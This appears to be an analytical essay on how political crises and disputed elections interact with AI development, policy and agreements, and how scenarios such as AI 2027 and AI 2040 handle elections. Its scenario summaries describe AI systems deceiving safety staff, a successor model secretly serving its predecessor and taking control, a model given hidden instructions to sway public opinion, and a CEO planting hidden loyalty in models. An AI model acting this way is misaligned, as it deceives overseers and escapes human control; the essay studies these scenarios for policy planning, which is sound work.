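Several analysts in Washington thought the date was deliberate. *'AI's Sputnik Moment'* (2025), from FDD, a think tank that favours a hard line on China, called the timing an apparently "calculated move" to shake confidence in American leadership. Gregory Allen, an AI specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, was more definite, calling the timing "political in nature" in the center's *The Evening*. He argued that China badly wanted to show that export controls were futile.

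Kevin Xu rejects this in Interconnect's *China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI*. R1 came out just over a week before Chinese New Year, and engineers want to launch a product, watch it for a few days and then go home for the holiday. Xu adds that R1 disrupted other Chinese laboratories' plans more than it disrupted anything in Washington. Alibaba's team cancelled their holidays, slept at the office and released a competing model on Chinese New Year's Eve.

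ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Rings in the Year of the Horse* (2026) describes the same rush of releases a year later, before the February 2026 holiday, when no US presidential handover was near. If DeepSeek was going to release R1 on one of the last ten working days before the 2025 holiday, it had about a one in ten chance of landing on inauguration day by accident, which is likely enough that the timing doesn't need a special explanation.

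The dates also contradict some suspicions. R1 came out on 20 January, the day before Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project, at the White House. Analysts quoted by Fortune nevertheless saw the Chinese releases as an answer to Stargate. According to IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, DeepSeek also seems to have had few ties to the government before its success, although its founder was invited to an official meeting on the day of the release. A political motive remains possible, but the holiday explains the timing well enough.

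There is even less reason to think that DeepSeek exploited a distracted government. Its researchers had done the work before the handover, and according to the CSET newsletter, it was entirely plausible that the company had bought many of its chips legally before October 2023. A rival that wanted to exploit a disputed succession would more likely steal model weights or smuggle chips while officials were busy, and outsiders might not learn of either for years.

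American companies also time their announcements to politics. AEI's *Trump's Big, Bold AI Gamble* (2025) recounts that OpenAI's chief executive reportedly told Trump he had launched Stargate after and because of the election. The election may have changed the announcement and the size of the promise, but builders had been working on the first site, in Texas, since mid-2024.

Companies can delay releases for political reasons too. In March 2024 OpenAI's technology chief, Mira Murati, said that concern about elections was a factor in deciding when to release Sora, the company's video generator. OpenAI released it to the public in December, five weeks after the US election. The timing is consistent with a political delay, but the company also needed the time to make Sora cheaper and safer.

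### South Korea's AI law and martial law

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Enough members got inside to vote down martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. The Assembly impeached him on 14 December. On 26 December it passed the AI Basic Act, one of the world's first general AI laws, and the next day it impeached the acting president, Han Duck-soo.

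That last step briefly raised the question of who lawfully led the country. Yoon's party argued that removing an acting president took 200 votes, and only 192 members had voted for it. The Assembly's speaker had ruled that 151 were enough. Han stepped aside while the Constitutional Court considered the case, and the finance minister, Choi Sang-mok, took over. The court agreed with the speaker 87 days later but reinstated Han because it found too little reason to remove him. South Korea avoided rival claimants largely because Han chose not to fight over the office before the ruling.

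The crisis delayed the AI law by a few weeks at most. The law combined 19 earlier bills, both main parties supported it, and the responsible committee had approved it on 26 November, a week before martial law. Choi's government formally published it in January 2025, and it took effect a year later, as planned. By then officials under an elected president, Lee Jae-myung, had written the detailed rules. A bill that still needed its main compromises on 3 December might have fared worse.

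Other AI policies were less secure. On the day it passed the AI law, the Assembly also voted to remove the official status of AI-based school textbooks, a favourite project of Yoon's. Choi vetoed the change in January. The crisis brought forward an election that changed the outcome. After Lee won, the Assembly passed the change again, and schools could ignore the new books.

The effect on computing power is harder to judge. In February 2025 Choi's government promised to obtain 10,000 advanced chips for national use, but the Assembly approved the extra money only on 1 May. The two parties were already fighting over the budget before martial law, so the crisis was not the only cause of the delay. No company bid for a national AI computing centre that May or June. Companies disliked the terms, which gave the state a majority stake, and a group led by Samsung SDS bid in October after officials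 relaxed them.

South Korea's political crisis barely disrupted its chip industry. In December 2024, the month of martial law and two impeachments, chip exports were worth $14.5 billion, almost a third more than a year earlier. Those sales reflected orders from before the crisis, but exports stayed strong in the following months. The fighting was over in a night, and nobody attacked a power station or a port. A longer conflict could have disrupted the industry much more, because it needs constant electricity and imported chemicals.

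### Strikes, sabotage and protest

Mass unrest can affect AI even if nobody doubts who is president. Workers can refuse to build or run data centres, saboteurs can cut power to them, and protesters can persuade local politicians to reject new ones. Most recorded cases are small, and the lawful ones have had the clearest effects on computing projects.

In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large data-centre project after residents packed public meetings to object to its water and power use. The developer changed the cooling system to use less water and pursued the project outside the city. In September Google withdrew a plan for a data centre in Indianapolis minutes before a council vote that it expected to lose. Such defeats delay particular sites and raise costs. They slow the whole industry only if companies run out of other places with enough electricity,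 which is becoming more likely as voters in many places reject data centres.

Sabotage has caused more sudden damage. On 3 January 2026 arsonists burned power cables in south-western Berlin and cut off about 45,000 households, some of them for more than four days. A letter claiming responsibility in the name of the far-left Volcano Group included complaints about the energy that AI uses. There is no sign that the attack slowed the training of any major model. Large data centres have their own generators, and companies can move much of their work elsewhere. Destroying a major transformer would be more serious, because a replacement can take years to arrive.

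Protesters have also attacked AI products. During the protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles in June 2025, people set fire to several of Waymo's driverless taxis, and the company suspended service in parts of the city. The cars were easy targets in the street, and many protesters distrusted their cameras. Waymo's research continued, and the episode is weak evidence of how people would treat a guarded rural site.

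Strikes have had less effect than one might expect. Samsung's largest union began an indefinite strike in July 2024, but the company reported no disruption to production, because chip factories are highly automated and many staff stayed at work. South Korean unions also called strikes against Yoon that December. A few specialists could have more effect than a large union. If all the engineers who keep a cluster running stayed home, a company might have to stop a training run within days, though AI could do some of their work during a takeoff.

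Unrest can also bring more AI into policing. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that allowed a ban on the Budapest Pride march and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Well over 100,000 people marched in June, and the police then said they would not punish participants. Cases like this affect how governments use existing AI, but they have little to do with how fast companies develop new systems unless police and armies become major customers.

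The unrest that people fear most from AI, in which large numbers of newly unemployed workers protest for months, has not yet happened. The cases from 2025 and 2026 are a poor guide to it because most of the people involved were angry about something else.

### Whether a successor keeps an agreement

An American president can leave most international agreements without asking Congress. Donald Trump left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, less than three years after Barack Obama's government negotiated it. Treaties are harder to enter because two-thirds of the Senate must approve them, but in practice this has not stopped presidents from withdrawing.

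A lame-duck president has already made one agreement about AI. On 16 November 2024, 11 days after the election, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The statement set up no inspections and was not legally binding, so Trump had nothing to withdraw from. It may last because neither military wants to give up that control anyway.

In February 2025 the new Trump administration declined to sign a declaration that some 60 countries supported at an AI summit in Paris. A Harris administration would probably have signed, which suggests that the handover affected the decision. But countries can have other reasons to hold back, since Britain also refused and its government had not changed since the previous July. The network of government AI testing bodies that Biden's officials had launched in San Francisco in November 2024 continued under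 a new name.

Nuclear arms control offers a closer parallel to an agreement that limits AI. The New START treaty, which capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, was due to expire on 5 February 2021, 16 days after Biden took office. Trump's negotiators had not agreed an extension, but Biden and Vladimir Putin agreed one within a week of the inauguration, and it took effect two days before the deadline. If two people had still been claiming the presidency, Russia would not have known whose signature counted, and the treaty could have lapsed even though both claimants wanted to keep it.

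A ten-year agreement would span two or three American presidential inaugurations. If each one brought a new president with an 80% chance of keeping the agreement, it would have a 64% chance of surviving two and a 51% chance of surviving three. The 80% is invented, but any lasting deal between the United States and China, such as the one imagined in *AI 2040*, would face the same problem. Foreign governments can foresee this, and they may offer less to a president who is about to leave.

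Negotiators can reduce the risk by avoiding expiry dates near an inauguration and by requiring a year's notice before withdrawal, as the Paris climate agreement does. Inspectors and monitoring equipment already in place also give a new president something to lose by leaving. Notice periods help less during a takeoff, when a year could be longer than the whole period the agreement was meant to control.

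### Slower development or weaker restraint

The events of 2025 give little support to the view that a political crisis would slow AI development. The reasoning behind that view is that companies put off large investments when they can't predict the rules, and that unrest disrupts the supply of chips and power. But Microsoft and Meta kept their spending plans after the shock of R1, as IGCC noted, and American companies went on building through a change of government, a long shutdown and repeated changes to the chip rules. Competition between these companies seems to have mattered more than uncertainty about policy. Local opposition to data centres has stopped projects, but it does not depend on a national crisis.

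The opposite view is that a crisis removes restraint while research continues, and part of it has much better evidence. After the 2025 handover, the new administration ended mandatory safety reporting and the first American export controls on model weights, and officials took nearly two years to settle on a replacement for the chip rule. Yet most of this happened because the new president opposed the old rules, and an administration that wanted stricter ones could have used the same powers to issue them. BIS (2026) announced the stricter chip rule of November 2026 as the work of the Treasury and the National Security Council. South Korea passed an AI law in the middle of its crisis. There is only weak evidence that vacancies by themselves loosened control over companies or that foreign rivals gained from the distraction.

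Rapid AI progress could make government delays matter much more than they did in 2025. Suppose the outgoing administration responded to the hypothetical milestone of 12 December 2028 by issuing a rule the same day, and gave companies 120 days to comply, the same time Raimondo gave the public to comment. The rule would take full effect on 11 April 2029. By then, the four months in which Davidson thought AI might make three years of progress would be almost over. A new commerce secretary could also have announced at any point since 20 January that nobody needed to comply.

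## How AI scenarios and crisis exercises treat elections

Nobody has lived through an AI takeoff, so officials preparing for one have to rely on written scenarios and on exercises in which people play presidents, generals and company leaders. Vice President JD Vance read the scenario *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and former senior officials have played in games about disputed elections. Readers and players rehearse only the crises that the designers include.

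### The election in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. By September 2027 its newest model, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human, and the safety staff find signs that it is deceiving them. A whistleblower leaks their memo in October. Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The story then splits into two endings, in which the committee votes six to four either to slow down or to carry on.

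The election appears in the slowdown ending. In November 2027 the president uses the Defense Production Act to close the advanced AI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The companies' leaders cooperate in return for a place in the project. The enlarged committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. The full committee must approve any change to the AI's written rules, and every member can read the logs of what the others ask the models.

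In March 2028 the vice president is running for president and trailing badly. The latest model, Safer-3, could be the world's best campaign adviser, but nobody on the committee can consult it in secret because of the logs. Some members argue that a sitting government should be free to ask Safer-3 which policies people want, since this benefits the public too. Others reply that the same argument applies to every candidate. The committee gives both major parties equal access, partly out of idealism and partly because members fear that someone would expose unequal access.

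In one scenario, superintelligence arrives in April 2028, seven months before the presidential election and about nine months before the inauguration. In July the United States and China agree on a treaty, which lifts the vice president in the polls, and by September he leads by five points. Voters ask him who controls the AI. His opponent wants to put Congress in charge, but the vice president says Congress would be too slow. This answer satisfies most of the public, and he wins easily in November.

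Equal access is a promising rule for a disputed succession because the committee adopts it before anyone has lost. But the rule lasts only while enough members choose to keep it, and the committee includes the president and several allies but few supporters of the opposition candidate. Equal access also doesn't stop the AI from influencing voters directly. The smaller version of the superintelligent model released to the public in May has secret instructions to improve public feeling about AI. This could help the vice president, who is defending the government's record on AI, even though both candidates can use the same AI to write speeches. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the vice president's recovery to the treaty, a slower arms race and more openness, and do not discuss how the secret instructions might have affected the vote.

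The story also doesn't explain who takes the committee's government seats when the administration changes, although the chapter after the election covers all of 2029. An appendix addresses the larger problem that a committee with so much power cannot leave elections alone forever. It must either give up control, perhaps to Congress after its members fall out, or end democracy. Kokotajlo and colleagues find both outcomes plausible and think the real struggle would probably have taken place in 2028, unseen by outsiders.

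Another appendix comes closer to a disputed succession. It suggests that in an ambiguous constitutional crisis, military AI could follow its best interpretation of the law, or stay out and leave the matter to human soldiers. Neither of the scenario's endings includes such a crisis, however.

The race ending does not mention an election. Agent-4 builds a successor, Agent-5, which secretly works for Agent-4's ends and becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials. December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans could have kept control, so the November 2028 election would come 11 months too late. Leaving it out makes sense in this scenario, because a disputed result would only affect which candidate took Agent-5's advice. The two endings differ in what the committee decides, but both assume an undisputed presidency.

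Between the publication of *AI 2027* and August 2026, the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, moved into the next president's term and back again. He told Lawfare, a law and policy publication, that it was 2027 when the writing began, 2028 at publication, 2030 in late 2025 and about 2028 again in August 2026. The scenario's superhuman AI researcher arrives about 500 days before the presidential handover in January 2029, while any date in 2030 would be at least 346 days after it.

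### *AI 2040* and the mandate of 2028

The election has a larger role in *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. *AI 2040* describes what the group thinks governments should do, not what it expects them to do. In the scenario, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

In one scenario, AI dominates the 2028 presidential campaign, and the data centres under construction cost twice the American military budget. SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040* summarises the five plans the candidates argue over. The last column of the table is an inference about whose help the winner would need most.

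| Plan | Policy | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A | Slow down under a verified agreement with China | China, Congress, American companies and chip-making countries |
| B | Slow down a little while holding China back, from export controls up to sabotage | Allies and the security agencies |
| C | Use some of America's lead, now about six months, to improve safety | American companies, and Congress for lasting rules |
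| D | Race to superintelligence | Almost nobody's |
| S | Shut down development everywhere | Nearly every country with advanced chips |

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the authors left the election's winner ambiguous. Whoever wins carries out the plan they argued for, and the agreement with China follows in 2029. Nobody in the scenario disputes the election result.

If the election result were disputed, companies would continue their research while the claimants fought in court, so the country would be following Plan D by default, even if both candidates had campaigned against it. That would matter less in a scenario where superintelligence is due in 2030 than in one where it is due in 2028. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* places so much importance on who wins mainly because *AI 2040*, which it cites as a careful forecast, puts much of the probability in the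 presidential term from 2029 to 2033.

Even an undisputed election winner might not be able to carry out Plan A in *AI 2040*. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that "an election mandate is not an administrative apparatus." Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money, courts hear property claims, and treaties need the Senate. Yet the president in *AI 2040* quickly compels the companies, reorganises their computing power and commits the country to a ten-year regime. Friedman thinks the scenario assumes that America can direct industry as China does, and that China would be as open to auditors as America. The plan also needs declarations covering about 99% of the world's AI computing power within roughly three years, although *AI 2040* itself assesses much of the inspection technology as behind schedule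 or nonexistent.

Friedman objects that a test of a policy can't take for granted the political change that the policy depends on. Scott Alexander, who co-authored *AI 2027* and wrote some of the new text, concedes part of this. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, he explains that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while its rivals have to behave believably.

Kokotajlo has moved somewhat towards that view. He told Lawfare that he may regret writing a story in which nothing important happens until the deal with China, because serious domestic rules would probably come first and make a deal easier. Rodriguez and Cox, who also interviewed him, report one such rule, which would require companies to use 80% of their computing power for customers and only 20% for research. Rules like that would give some agency the staff and legal powers that Friedman says are missing, but they would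 not make lawsuits shorter or the Senate easier to persuade. Friedman's own proposal starts with narrow obligations and domestic laws that can survive a change of leaders, so the two now disagree mostly about speed.

A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that if both candidates compete to look tough on unpopular companies, the simplest promise is to take the companies over. The reader could not find that option in the scenario. Plan A does try to make a takeover less useful by spreading advanced AI across several countries so that one government cannot seize all of it.

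The deal would also have to outlast the president who signed it. According to Friedman, the authors give Plan A a 3–15% chance of happening, and the agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or being badly damaged within ten years. An agreement made in 2029 would face inaugurations in 2033 and 2037. If changes of president were the only danger, and both inaugurations were equally risky, the 48% would imply a risk of about 28% at each.

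Plan A's research transparency would matter a good deal in a disputed handover. Inspectors from several countries would monitor the data centres where all new AI training took place, and the activity there would be public. Judges and both claimants could then see how the models had been trained. This would make it much harder to build a hidden loyalty into a model, and easier to disprove a false rumour that a model had one.

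The other feature is a set of kill switches that would let the United States and China each destroy the new data centres if the deal broke down. Two claimants to the US presidency might both claim control of the American switch. The stakes would also be higher than in 2029. Kokotajlo guesses that AI research with 100 times as much computing power would go about ten times faster. If the step from automated research to superintelligence would otherwise take a year, it would take about five weeks, less than the time between a US presidential election and the inauguration.

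In the scenario, humans in 2040 hand what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer of government to AI that they have good reason to trust. Elected leaders still make policy, but the AI controls the nuclear weapons and refuses to help anyone attempt a coup. This arrangement would work well against a plotter with no legal case. In a real dispute over the vote count, each claimant would accuse the other of attempting a coup, and the AI would have to choose between them or keep the weapons from both.

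### Other scenarios and what they vary

*The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, builds five scenarios from two main variables: whether AI progress is fast or gradual, and whether one dominant actor or many competing ones develop it. Each scenario has two endings. In one of them, "Decentralised mayhem", criminals obtain powerful open models, and a newly elected American president promises to stamp out AI-based crime. The president takes office without trouble and has no visible effect on who controls the models.

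CFG also lists the assumptions behind each scenario. Those for "Plateau" concern the limits of training data, the weaknesses of AI agents, slow adoption by businesses and a shortage of money. An assumption about political stability would fit naturally in such a list, which shows readers what the authors held fixed.

In 2023, the British Government Office for Science published five AI scenarios for 2030. They differ in how capable AI is, who owns it and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how countries get along. The office meant them for testing policy in general, so it would have been odd to vary the date of one country's election.

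Elections play surprisingly little part in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), given that its main political claim is about the American state. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected AI to match human researchers around 2027 and the government to take charge of a national superintelligence project by 2027 or 2028. He preferred this to private control partly because the government has a chain of command and long-established checks and balances. His dates fall across a presidential election and handover, when a dispute could interrupt that chain of command.

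Two other works concern the seizure of power. In the AI Futures Project's *How an AI Company CEO Could Quietly Take Over the World* (2025), a company chief gains control by giving the company's models a hidden loyalty. The coup report by Davidson and colleagues treats elections mainly as a check that a leader might weaken or capture. Both deal directly with who controls AI, but the danger they describe comes from a plotter. A disputed vote count can leave that control uncertain even if everyone involved believes they are obeying the law.

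| Scenario | Is an election dated? | Is it disputed? | Does it change who controls the AI? | Is its timing varied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | Yes, November 2028 | No | No, the committee stays in control | No |
| *AI 2027*, race | No election | No | No, AI has already taken control | No |
| *AI 2040* | Yes, 2028 | No, though the winner has no name | Yes, the winner's plan governs the companies | Only by comparison with *AI 2027* |
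| CFG, "Decentralised mayhem" | Roughly, by mid-2029 | No | No | No, the main variables are speed and concentration |
| Government Office for Science | Not one of its five factors | Not one of its five factors | Ownership varies for other reasons | No |
| *Situational Awareness* | No part in the main argument | No part in the main argument | The government takes control, whoever leads it | No |
| *Everything converges in 2028* | Yes, 2028 | Not among its "wildcards" | Not discussed as a matter of control | No |

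The last row is an Axios forecast for business readers, not a full scenario. Axios expects both parties to have candidates hostile to AI, whose campaigns would worsen the public backlash. Like *AI 2040*, the forecast treats the election as something that changes AI policy, and the country knows who won in both.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that his group deliberately gives its scenarios different default years for superintelligence because it is unsure of the date. This is close to varying the timing offset, but *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* differ in so many other ways that a reader can't tell which differences come from the date.

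### Exercises about elections and exercises about AI

The best-known election exercise is the Transition Integrity Project, founded by the law professor Rosa Brooks and the historian Nils Gilman. More than 100 people, including former officials, campaign veterans and journalists, took part in its four games in June 2020. Teams played the two campaigns, elected officials from each party, career government staff, the media and the public. The teams took turns announcing moves, and dice helped decide whether a doubtful move worked. The games started from a clear win for Joe Biden, a narrow win for Biden, a win for Donald Trump in the electoral college without the popular vote, and a result too close to call.

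Only the game with a clear Biden win avoided a serious crisis. In the game that Trump won, the Biden team, led by Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign chairman John Podesta, refused to concede. Three western states threatened to secede, and the House backed Biden while the Senate backed Trump. That left two rival claimants to the presidency, and the outcome depended on what the armed forces would do.

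Four games can show that such a sequence is possible, but not how likely it is. Another weakness was that opponents of Trump played his side. Some of his supporters saw the project as a rehearsal for overturning his victory. In the real dispute that November, most courts and state officials followed the ordinary rules, and the country never had two people acting as president.

The Brennan Center for Justice organised the Democracy Futures Project in May and June 2024, with about 175 participants in five games. The games began after an inauguration, with a president who used the powers of the office against opponents. The president's side generally had the advantage, and its opponents were better at delaying it than at stopping it. This is useful evidence on how an incumbent might consolidate power, but the players did not have to resolve a dispute over who was president.

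AI exercises usually concern rivalry between countries or a loss of control over AI. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises of 2025, participants played the senior members of the National Security Council. In one, they faced a wave of damaging cyberattacks that could have come from a foreign state or from an AI acting on its own. They needed to know which before they could choose a response, but the government had few ready ways to find out. Because the players all advised the same president, they knew who would make the decision, even if they disagreed about what to do.

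In Intelligence Rising, a game that researchers at Cambridge helped develop, teams play governments and AI companies as they develop more powerful systems over several years. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) reviewed 43 sessions and found that teams tended to race one another, and that good endings usually required cooperation between players with strong reasons to compete. If one round of such a game covers a year, a 74-day transition window is too short to be played separately.

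The AI Futures Project ran tabletop exercises while writing *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo and colleagues say the exercises forced them to be concrete. Kokotajlo would like officials to take such games as seriously as armed forces do. He told Lawfare that in a war game before the Battle of Midway in 1942, a Japanese officer playing the Americans placed their fleet to the north and wrecked the attacking force. The planners dismissed the result because they assumed the Americans did not know the attack was coming, but the Americans did know, and their fleet was waiting.

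There seems to be no public account of an exercise that gave players both a disputed presidency and an AI milestone. Such an exercise would not be hard to design. RAND's game could have two groups of advisers, each with its own president, and a team playing the company that receives orders from both. The organisers could run it several times with the same AI news but different court rulings, then compare what that team did.

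### Why authors might leave the coincidence out

Scenarios grow quickly when authors add variables. *AI 2027* runs to about 50 pages and has two endings. It would need 18 if each ending allowed for three election results (a clear win by either candidate or a disputed result) and three timings for an AI milestone (before, during or after the transition window). Kokotajlo and colleagues explored many other branches but published only two.

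Kokotajlo described *AI 2027* as the team's best guess, at each moment, of what was most likely to happen next. Based on the historical record, the chance of a disputed election is between 5% and 29%, so an undisputed one is always the more likely next step. A story built this way will leave out nearly every event with a one-in-five chance, even though some of those events will probably happen. If a story has ten steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is only 11%.

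Scenario authors also have good reason to be wary of combining two dramatic events. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often rate a detailed story as more likely than a simpler one that it contains. In their study, professional forecasters gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a complete break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union than others gave to a break for any reason, even though the second possibility includes the first. A vivid account of two presidents fighting over a superintelligence could mislead readers in the same way. Authors can guard against this by estimating how likely the combination is. For most views of when a year-long takeoff might start, the chance that it overlaps with a serious dispute is 1.5–15%, which is high enough to plan for but too low to be a central forecast.

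Fear of seeming partisan is probably another reason, though this is a guess about motives. A story about a disputed election has to include a loser who objects, and readers will ask which party that is and whether the objection is justified. *AI 2027* uses an invented company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one, and *AI 2040* does not name a winner. Alexander says the team moved its ideas on sharing out the galaxies to an epilogue and a supplement for fear of putting off policymakers in Washington. The accusations against the Transition Integrity Project show that people who write about disputed elections face a real risk.

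Some authors may think that politics will not matter much by then. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that AI becomes so important that "everything else just sort of gets steamrolled by it". That view is reasonable for the race ending, but it fits the slowdown ending less well, because a committee that includes the president decides how fast to develop AI and a treaty changes an election.

Leaving out a contested election is easier to defend in a forecast than in a plan, because a forecast's readers want to know what is most likely, and a clear winner is most likely. A plan should also work when something goes wrong, and Kokotajlo argues that writing out a scenario can reveal a plan's hidden flaws. By that standard, *AI 2040* would benefit from a version in which two candidates claim to have won the 2028 election.

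### One scenario on three calendars

*AI 2027* gives a date for every step of its slowdown ending, which makes that ending a good one to test. The test moves every step later by the same amount, either eight months or a year, while the election stays on 7 November 2028. It also assumes a close election, with courts still deciding the results in two states on 12 December. The test is an illustration, not a forecast.

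| Event | As written | Eight months later | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whistleblower leaks the safety memo | October 2027 | June 2028 | October 2028 |
| The president merges the AI projects, and the committee sets its rules | November 2027 | July 2028 | November 2028 |
| Safer-3 becomes the best campaign adviser | February 2028 | October 2028 | February 2029 |
| Superintelligence arrives | April 2028 | December 2028 | April 2029 |
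| The president tells the public | May 2028 | January 2029 | May 2029 |
| The United States and China agree a treaty | July 2028 | March 2029 | July 2029 |

On the original calendar, voters have known about superintelligence for six months, and the committee has given both parties equal access since March. The committee would still have to decide whether that access covers lawsuits and lobbying after election day, or only the campaign. If it covers both, each party would have superhuman lawyers and neither would gain much. A disputed result would put the treaty at greater risk. The treaty requires both countries to replace their AI chips with ones that can run only approved models, and by October most have not been replaced. If nobody knew who would be president on 20 January, China would have to decide whether to continue without knowing who would be responsible for honoring America's commitments.

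If the story's events happened eight months later, the vice president would probably lose the election. He was trailing badly until the treaty, which would now come four months after the vote. If the race were still close enough to go to court, superintelligence would arrive during the dispute. The outgoing president would know about it from the committee, but the challenger would have no seat there, and the public would hear nothing until January. The committee would have debated equal access only around election day, when members could already guess which side equal access would help.

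At noon on 20 January, the committee's government seats would also be in dispute. Any change to the AI's rules needs the full committee, so two people claiming the president's seat could block every change, including an urgent safety fix. Only the executives would hold undisputed seats, and they might decide to carry on without the other members.

If the story moves by a year, superintelligence arrives 71 to 100 days after the handover. The courts would probably have finished by then, and a single president would be in charge, though with few appointees in place. This calendar would therefore look the safest of the three to a planner who considered only the date of superintelligence, but earlier events would fall close to the election. The memo would leak in the last weeks of the campaign, and the merger would take place in November 2028, the month of the election. If the merger came after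 the vote, an outgoing president would be moving five companies' computing power into one project and filling the government's seats on its committee while two states were still in court. The next president could replace those officials in January, but returning the five companies' data centres would be much harder.
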